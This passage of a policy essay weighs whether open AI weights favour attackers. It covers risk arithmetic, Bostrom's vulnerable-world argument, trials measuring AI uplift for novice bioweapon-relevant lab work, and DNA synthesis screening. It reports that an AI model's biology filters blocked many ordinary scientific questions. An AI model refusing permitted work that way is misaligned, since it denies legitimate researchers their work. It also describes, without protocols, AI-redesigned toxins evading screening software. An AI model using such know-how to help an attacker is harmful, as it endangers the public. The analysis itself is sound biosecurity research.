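But the optimistic result assumes that defenders invest in defence, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that the benefits go to those who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems. In contests between AI agents, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant advantage for attackers when defenders had to keep their services running. However, every team in such a contest has an active defender, which a hospital with old software and no security staff may lack.

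### The arithmetic of many actors

Wide access also changes how many people could attack. Suppose each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that one actor doesn't is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With a million actors, this is about 63% if *p* is one in a million and about 1% if *p* is one in a hundred million.

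The danger accumulates over time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation is likely to last. The chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after roughly 0.7/(*Np*) years, which is about eight months in the first case and 70 years in the second.

To gauge how large *N* might become, Sotos counted the people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million names, some 180,000 of them on five or more articles. Not all of these people can build a weapon, but he used the count to show how many might be able to exploit a dangerous technique if someone discovered one. If 10,000 people could do so and each had a *p* of one in ten million, the chance of catastrophe would reach 1% in ten years. With a million such people, keeping the ten-year chance to 1% would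 require a *p* of one in a billion.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, which combines the chance that a person tries with the chance that the attempt succeeds. Very few people want to kill at random on a huge scale, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the chance that someone tries is not zero. Giving a model to more people adds danger only if some of them would attempt an attack, but a single competent group that would try may add a great deal.

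The formula also treats the actors as identical and independent. If the average *p* is one in a million because one person in the million is certain to succeed, the chance of catastrophe is 100%, not 63%. Shared causes can lower the chance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a weapon cannot work at all, and otherwise each person's *p* is two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is only about 43%. One attack may inspire imitators, or lead to a crackdown that stops the next one.

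Defence works by lowering *p* or by reducing the number of people who can attack. Measures that stop 99 of every 100 otherwise successful attempts would lower *p* from one in a million to one in a hundred million, and the yearly risk from 63% to 1%. This gain would disappear if *N* grew a hundredfold, or if one attacker found a way past the defences and told the others.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

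In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention made mass destruction easy. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it, and he thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly by luck.

His main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could close its physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. If it banned glass, people would still have plenty of old glass. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

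Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

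The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from one release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Limiting access to AI would not remove some other vulnerabilities he describes, such as weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, because wide access doesn't cause them.

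His general remedy is strong global governance together with policing that stops nearly every attempt in advance. In an extreme version, everybody wears cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output.

One objection is that this system would be ideal for a dictator. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government, once captured by a bad ideology, might never allow an alternative. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he doubts that governments can safely wait for a clear threat, because the system would take years to build and they might get only days of warning. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that even this could make oppression more likely.

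No civilisation has yet destroyed itself with its own inventions, but this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since few past inventions let a small group kill millions. A better objection is that the hypothesis has no date or probability attached, so hardly any evidence could refute it. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true and says only that nobody should be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is a good reason to look for black balls, but it can't show that a particular model is one.

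### The unilateralist's curse

Wide access can cause harm even if everyone means well. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, thinking they would do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such mistakes are likely. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, each estimates its value with some random error. The action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic person's estimate.

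Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person will wrongly judge the action good about 16% of the time. The many-actors formula then gives a chance of about 50% that at least one of four people makes this mistake, rising to 82% for ten people and 97% for twenty. By the same calculation, if twenty developers each had a model that was too dangerous to publish, at least one would almost certainly publish it, even if they all cared only about the common good.

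Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, require a larger expected benefit, or defer to a vote or a law. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until attendees at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines.

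*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting alone have done much more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour such people, but reply that the successes may be more memorable than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it was useful.

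Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will catch the danger. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups.

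Publishing weights is more like releasing rabbits than passing on a drug, because it can't be reversed after a later trial. But the 97% figure is too simple for AI. Developers who use the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them don't provide twenty independent judgements. Commercial motives can also push them towards or against publishing. Letting any one developer veto a release would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer would decide for everyone.

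### Five features that decide the balance

Whether equal access favours attackers in a particular field depends mainly on five things:

- *Whether the harm spreads by itself.* A bomb damages one place, and an attacker who wants to destroy a second city needs a second bomb. A contagious germ or a self-copying computer program can turn one success into thousands.
- *How fast defenders can make and install a remedy.* Sotos lists the steps after a biological attack: detecting it, identifying the agent, then developing, testing, manufacturing, distributing and administering a treatment, all before the disease takes hold. AI that designs a drug in an hour shortens only one of them.
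- *Whether every target needs protection.* An attacker who can choose among a million targets will look for the weakest. Defenders do better if a few barriers protect everyone, or if protecting most people also stops the harm from reaching the rest.
- *Whether defenders can identify and deter attackers.* A thief who expects to go to prison may give up, and a state may fear retaliation. Bostrom points out that this fails against people who are willing to die, even if they are sure to be caught.
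- *Whether the attack needs scarce materials.* Physical shortages can protect people even when the instructions are public. In Bostrom's imaginary world of easy nuclear bombs, the ingredients are in every home, so this protection is gone.

One strong feature can make up for several weak ones. No defence can save a city centre once a nuclear bomb has exploded there, but the shortage of suitable uranium and plutonium keeps the number of possible attackers very small.

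### Whether one exception is enough

A general-purpose model helps with many subjects at once, so its weights could improve defence in ninety-nine fields and still enable an unstoppable attack in the hundredth. Better defence in the other fields would not undo the deaths from that attack. A single serious exception is therefore enough to refute premise 3.

An attacker-dominant technology makes wide access to AI unsafe only if the model provides something that attackers lack and cannot easily get elsewhere, and some of the people with access are willing to try an attack. A chatbot that explains nuclear physics does not supply the enriched uranium needed for a bomb, but the same explanation could be catastrophic if nuclear bombs required only glass, metal and a battery. Even when these conditions hold, the argument applies only to models that are good enough to help attackers, and it does not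 settle who should control those models.

Supporters of open weights reasonably reply that police, laboratories and companies that sell biological supplies will have the same model as the terrorist. On this view, equal gains in intelligence may help attackers for a while but favour defenders in the long run.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model supports this where defenders can find and close nearly all the gaps, but it does not show how long that will take. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year until defences are ready, and they take seven years, the total chance is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. Halving the time reduces it to about 31%. Nobody can recall published weights, so it matters greatly whether defences are ready before the weights are published. For this reason, Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

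The reply omits one advantage defenders have, which is that large companies and governments own far more compute than any terrorist and can put many more copies of a model to work on defence. The same concentration of compute that weakens open weights as a check on power could therefore help defenders. But extra copies help only while defenders are short of ideas or analysis. They can't build a factory overnight or show within a day that a vaccine is safe for a year.

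Civilisation might also never become safe, even in the long run. Sotos imagines a million possible attacks, each of which takes a year to counter, leaving civilisation vulnerable for a million years. His example assumes that every attack needs its own remedy. A defence that worked against a class of attacks would greatly shorten that period.

Biology is the field most often suggested as attacker-dominant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. But today's defences are modest, and the advantage might disappear if governments spent much more on them, so this finding doesn't establish attacker dominance.

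## How far AI helps people make biological weapons

Even if attackers have the advantage in biology, publishing a model's weights adds to the danger only as far as the model helps them. Researchers call this help *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can accomplish with a model than with other resources such as the internet. Models give untrained people a lot of uplift on written biology tests, but they gave little or none in the largest laboratory trial so far.

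### From an idea to an attack

An attacker has to get through roughly five stages, and a model can affect some of them more than others:

- *Design* means choosing an agent or planning changes to one. This is work with information, so a model can help directly.
- *Materials* have to come from a supplier. A model can explain what a project needs but can't provide it.
- *Laboratory work* turns the materials into a working agent. A model can advise, but a person or a machine has to do the work.
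- *Production* means making enough of the agent and keeping it effective. Published studies of AI have hardly touched this stage.
- *Release* exposes people to the agent. A model might help with planning, but there is very little public evidence about this either.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path. She also asks whether a model could motivate someone to cause harm, and says the risk along the whole path is very hard to test.

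The many steps in making a biological weapon protect people because an attacker has to succeed at every one. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success, which makes the total chance 0.5^7, or less than 1%. If a model raised two of those chances to 90%, the total would still be only 2.5%.

But this assumes one try per step. Someone who can recognise a failure and try each step up to three times has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5^3) of completing any one step and about a 39% chance of completing all seven. A model that helps people notice and correct mistakes could therefore matter more than one that only supplies instructions.

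### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

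Three core tasks stood in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Active Site chose a low-risk virus that can't reproduce by itself. It also included a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, and an extra task, measuring RNA.

The staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

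The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial is therefore relevant to open-weight models, which also lack such filters when downloaded.

Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group:

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
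| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P value for the core tasks together was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group did it about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the other group. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion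 rate on 21 of them. It could do better on almost every step and still have a lower completion rate for the whole sequence, because so few people completed the sequence that one or two could reverse the order.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, which left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners five times as successful, but it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

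The results also show a weakness in Olvera's multiplication. If success at each core task had been independent, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual shares were much higher. One reason is that people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Another is probably that some participants were better than others at everything, so an able beginner has a better chance than the averages suggest.

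Most experts had expected AI to help much more than it did. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%.

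The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median would be 0.7%. They evidently thought that laboratory skill matters but that most attempts would still fail at other stages.

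### Bad advice or lack of skill

Some readers took the trial as proof that the main barrier is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. Others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compared these explanations by studying the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, carried out the analysis together.

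They concentrated on the part of the DNA task that needs only a computer: deciding which pieces to join and by what method. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, and the other 44 may not all have lacked manual skill, as the original count suggested.

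According to the notebooks, 27 participants used a wrong combination in their last attempt, including four whom Hong and colleagues had already counted as wrong. Another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the manual part from 21% to 41%.

The higher figure may exaggerate what the others could have done with better advice, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Even with a workable plan, most participants failed. Still, the distinction between bad advice and lack of skill matters, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than a beginner can acquire skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. They expect that future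 trials could find more uplift.

Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, also blames the models' errors. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes him as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### Why written tasks give a different result

Beginners gained much more from models of the same period on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight test sets related to biological risk. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it rose from 5% to 28%, above the 22% that experts scored without AI.

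Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. This comparison probably favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. The models alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%.

The advantage disappeared on a long virology design task, where the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, so nobody needed AI to find it. That may explain the result, although some participants also received incomplete instructions. If having the paper is the explanation, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from AI helping people find the right source, which trained biologists need less help with.

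Almost 90% of the people using AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. At least on these questions, the closed models of mid-2025 offered little more protection than open ones.

Before the Active Site trial, hands-on studies were tiny. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment. Some had an AI model as well as the internet. Those with the AI model did slightly better, but with ten people this could easily have been luck.

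A beginner can do well on a test and badly in a laboratory for several reasons. Experts write the test questions, so the questions already contain the right technical terms and the facts that matter. In a laboratory, beginners have to work out what to ask. About 40% of the AI group at Active Site never gave a model a picture, though a photograph might have helped explain a failed experiment. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

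Beginners also have trouble recognising wrong answers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War biological weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. A mistake that would lose someone one question on a test may ruin weeks of work in a laboratory.

Laboratory evidence is also messier than test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the selected images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. In a different set of tests, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), models did better at drawing conclusions from experimental results than at questions that depended on an expert's sense of the most likely explanation or the best approach.

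Finally, some things are easier to show than to describe. Both groups at Active Site named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and develop a feel for delicate procedures that they can't get from text. Living organisms react to small differences in handling, so a procedure that works for one person may fail for another. Partly for this reason, well-funded state weapons programmes with trained staff often fell short of their aims.

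*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that assessments relying on this barrier create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. They use these examples to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a model can put it into words.

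They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so anyone may still have a copy. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

However, they did not test whether a beginner could follow the guidance. At Active Site, people with newer models and a fully equipped laboratory mostly failed at a simpler project. The Norwegian case shows that an amateur can sometimes succeed alone at difficult chemistry, but it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded. It also involved an explosive, which, unlike a pathogen, doesn't have to be kept alive.

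The trial also gives only partial support to the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier. With only the internet, 55% of beginners managed to grow cells, a task expected to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. The models did badly at choosing pieces of DNA, which requires no manual skill. Tacit knowledge is probably a barrier, but for some tasks it is a lower one than experts assumed, and nobody can yet cleanly separate its effect from that of bad advice.

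The need for tacit knowledge also protects people less if beginners have time to acquire it. The participants had only eight weeks of part-time work, whereas a determined person might practise for years. On the other hand, the participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one continuous project, and Active Site had simplified some of the tasks.

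### Help for people who already have training

A trained biologist can ask better questions, recognise many errors and carry out much of the work. According to an article in Hindustan Times, Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at a British research centre, said that people with advanced degrees in biology may be more likely than beginners to benefit from AI's help.

But there are far fewer trained biologists than beginners. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale. A country of 300 million would have about 300 such people, while 200,000 trained biologists would include only 0.2 on average. For the biologists to be the greater danger, each one who wanted to kill would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner who did. That is possible if beginners have practically no chance of getting through all five stages.

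Past attacks give some reason to worry about people with scientific training. American investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But training isn't enough by itself, since the cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific degrees and its biological attacks still failed.

The evidence about trained people is mixed. Anthropic found that its models helped people with doctorates work much faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments than people with only the internet. Yet every plan contained errors that would have made it fail. The models also encouraged unworkable ideas, and one evaluator found that Anthropic's Mythos suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

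In a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a common laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments. This shows that a model can contribute useful ideas when trained people carry them out and report the results. The project did not compare scientists with and without AI, so it doesn't measure how much more they can do with AI's help.

Some people argue that developers should pay more attention to how much AI helps experts than to how much it helps novices, because experts benefit first. By the time a model can guide a complete beginner through the work, it may have been helping people with partial training for a long time, so a developer that waits for a trial with novices to find a large effect could notice the danger too late. This is a strong reason to test both experts and novices. Testing only people with doctorates would be a mistake,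 though, because a student with some biology and a talent for using AI could benefit more than either a novice or a leading specialist.

### What newer models and specialised tools change

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers one of the strongest models of late 2026. An early version with its biological filters off scored about 61% on the virology test used by Zhang and colleagues, while experts scored 22%. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored only about three percentage points lower and did better than the new model on two other biology tests. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability. But the written scores were already so far above the experts' that small changes in them are a poor guide to how much the model helps in a laboratory.

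Models now also act as agents that operate other software. *Specialised biological models* are trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences and produce new sequences. Using them used to require some skill with scientific software. If a general model can operate them, a person could describe a goal in plain language and leave the technical steps to that model.

AI agents can sometimes use protein design tools, but not reliably. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), general-purpose models had to complete a series of tasks with these tools. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on every task that involved running the tools. It succeeded only 30% of the time on two of those tasks, so it would complete both on the first try in about 9% of cases if the results were independent. Human experience still made a difference. On one task, people who had used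 such tools before scored 94%, while those with only the minimum qualifications scored 72%.

SecureBio tested whether agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks and in some cases beat the published results. Keeping a specialised model's weights private gives less protection if an agent can make a similar model from the paper. Whoever rebuilds it still needs suitable data and enough compute, but many biological models are small compared with a large language model.

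Robots can also do some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The first versions contained programming errors, but the model corrected them using the error messages, and all three real experiments succeeded. Only 16% of Active Site's AI group succeeded at joining DNA, although the two tests differed too much for a direct comparison. Robots reduce the manual skill needed for this kind of step, but they cost money, and someone has to set them up and notice when a result makes no biological sense.

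The most striking result from specialised models is the design of *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect bacteria. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced that AI had helped to write complete working genomes for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. They used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2, and 16 of the designs became bacteriophages that infected and killed *E. coli*. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that these viruses do not infect humans.

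The work shows that AI can design a whole virus, beyond giving advice on copying an existing one, but not that it can design one that spreads among people. Scientists can test many phage designs quickly and safely on bacteria in a dish, but they have no comparable way to test human transmission. The team members were also experts with excellent laboratories. For now, specialised models probably increase what skilled groups might achieve more than they increase the number of people who could carry out an attack.

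### What no study has measured

Nobody has published a repeat of the Active Site trial with late-2026 models. Active Site planned a follow-up for 2026 but had not released results by early December. After seeing the first results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just overestimated the effect of AI and made cautious guesses, and the analysis of the conversations gives a reason to think those guesses might now be too low.

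Even a repeat could miss an important change if it were no larger than the first trial. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. Luca Righetti, a senior author who later drew lessons from the first trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million. He thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than the money.

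Other gaps are harder to fill:

- No published trial has compared trained biologists with and without AI across a whole laboratory project.
- Researchers have not run a trial of this size with an open-weight model that someone has altered for biological work.
- Public experiments have not tested whether AI helps people make real disease-causing viruses or bacteria, and doing so could violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.
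- No study has tested whether AI helps people keep an agent in the right conditions for long enough to produce it on a large scale.

Researchers therefore have to estimate the total risk from separate parts of the process. This leaves the dangerous final stages almost untested, and a good score at one stage doesn't show how often an attacker would complete all five.

Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the faster written tests that developers use for each new model. He adds that this makes sense only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a release. A developer can't do that once it has published a model's weights, so it would need the trial results before release. The Active Site trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months,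 so waiting that long would delay a model by more than the existing gap.

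## Whether defences against biological attack can keep pace

Delaying a model's release by several months makes people safer only if they use the time to prepare. Dario Amodei doubts that preparation would be enough against a biological attack. In his July statement for Anthropic, he contrasted a weapon that can be made quickly with a defence that takes years, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explains that pathogens spread by themselves, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations.

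AI may eventually help beginners carry out biological attacks, but it gave them little or no help in the largest laboratory trial so far. Vaccines are slow, but other defences are faster, and several can be in place before anyone attacks.

### The race between spread and response

Suppose 100 people catch a new disease in one week, and each infects two others the week after. New infections double every week, so 14 weeks later about 1.6 million people (100 × 2^14) catch it in a single week. At that rate, the disease would run out of people to infect after about six months. Real outbreaks slow down before that, because people become immune or stay at home.

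COVID-19 vaccines were by far the fastest ever made for a new disease. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December. The table gives the time that the fastest developer needed for each step:

| Step | Time taken | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 days | Almost nothing for a familiar kind of virus, perhaps a lot for a strange one |
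| Preparing it for the first volunteer | 9 weeks | Some of the laboratory work and planning |
| Human trials and authorisation | 37 weeks | Analysis and paperwork, but not the wait to see whether people stay healthy |
| Reaching half the world's population | About another year | Planning, but not the building of factories or the giving of injections |

AI is already speeding up some of this work. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic also uses AI to scan thousands of pages of documents for problems in clinical trials. But vaccine design took only two days in 2020, so an AI that did it instantly would have brought the first vaccinations forward by two days.

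In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. In the example above, weekly infections would reach about two million by then, and most people would still be waiting for a dose. Meeting the goal depends mainly on preparation: testing prototype vaccines against each family of viruses, keeping trial sites ready, and building factories that can switch products. Britain has made a start on the factories. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* lists the opening of Moderna's vaccine plant at Harwell among the past year's achievements.

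COVID-19 was also a favourable case for vaccine development, because scientists had studied related viruses for years and knew which protein to target. They still have no vaccine against HIV after four decades of work. An attacker might choose a pathogen that is similarly hard to vaccinate against. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that adversaries can now design threats to defeat stockpiled treatments and escape surveillance built for natural diseases. AI could help defenders most with unfamiliar pathogens, because designing a vaccine for one might take years.

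Defenders also need access to capable models, and safeguards can hinder their work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with biology filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary questions. Hindustan Times reports that an update in August 2026 cut these false alarms by about 85%, and that Anthropic began giving vetted scientists more access in September. A vaccine laboratory with its own copy of an open-weight model would not have had this problem. This is an advantage of public weights, though vetted access can provide much of it without giving attackers the same freedom.

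### Synthesis screening

Many laboratories buy DNA and RNA made to order. In *synthesis screening*, the seller compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This can stop an attack before anything is released. Screening works the same way whether the customer planned the project with a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

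For years screening was voluntary in the United States, and it often failed. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 36 of 38 sellers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In a June 2026 open letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

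The White House issued a narrower rule on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the rule requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more *nucleotides*, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

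The rule also covers *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Researchers who break the rule can lose their funding immediately and their eligibility for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the US change from voluntary to verified screening of synthetic DNA orders real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The same article lists several gaps in the new rule. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, foreign buyers or the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to replace but don't have to. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that sellers need not screen the shortest orders, and that each seller sees only what a customer buys from it. NIST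 must also do a lot of work quickly without assured funding.

Congress could close the largest gap with screening rules that cover every seller and buyer, and bills in both chambers would go some way towards this. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may also adopt American standards to keep American customers, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

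Even universal screening of DNA orders would depend on software recognising which sequences are dangerous. In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, began testing whether AI could disguise a toxin from such software. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that they used open-source design tools to produce thousands of versions of a known toxic protein, keeping its predicted structure but making its sequence look unfamiliar. Most of these versions might have escaped DNA companies' screening systems. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that in some tests every version got through.

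Microsoft and its partners spent ten months developing a patch and distributing it to DNA companies before publishing the study on 2 October 2025. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary compilation, gives a detection rate of about 97% after the patch. The experiment took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been poisonous. Toxins also can't spread from person to person, so the study has little relevance to pandemics.

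In this case, giving attackers and defenders the same tools favoured the defenders. They looked for the weakness first, kept quiet until they had repaired it, and needed only a fairly small number of companies to install the repair. They might do less well against something that resembles no known danger. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out that checking against a list of known dangers can miss new pathogens and also raises many false alarms, which people must review at some expense.

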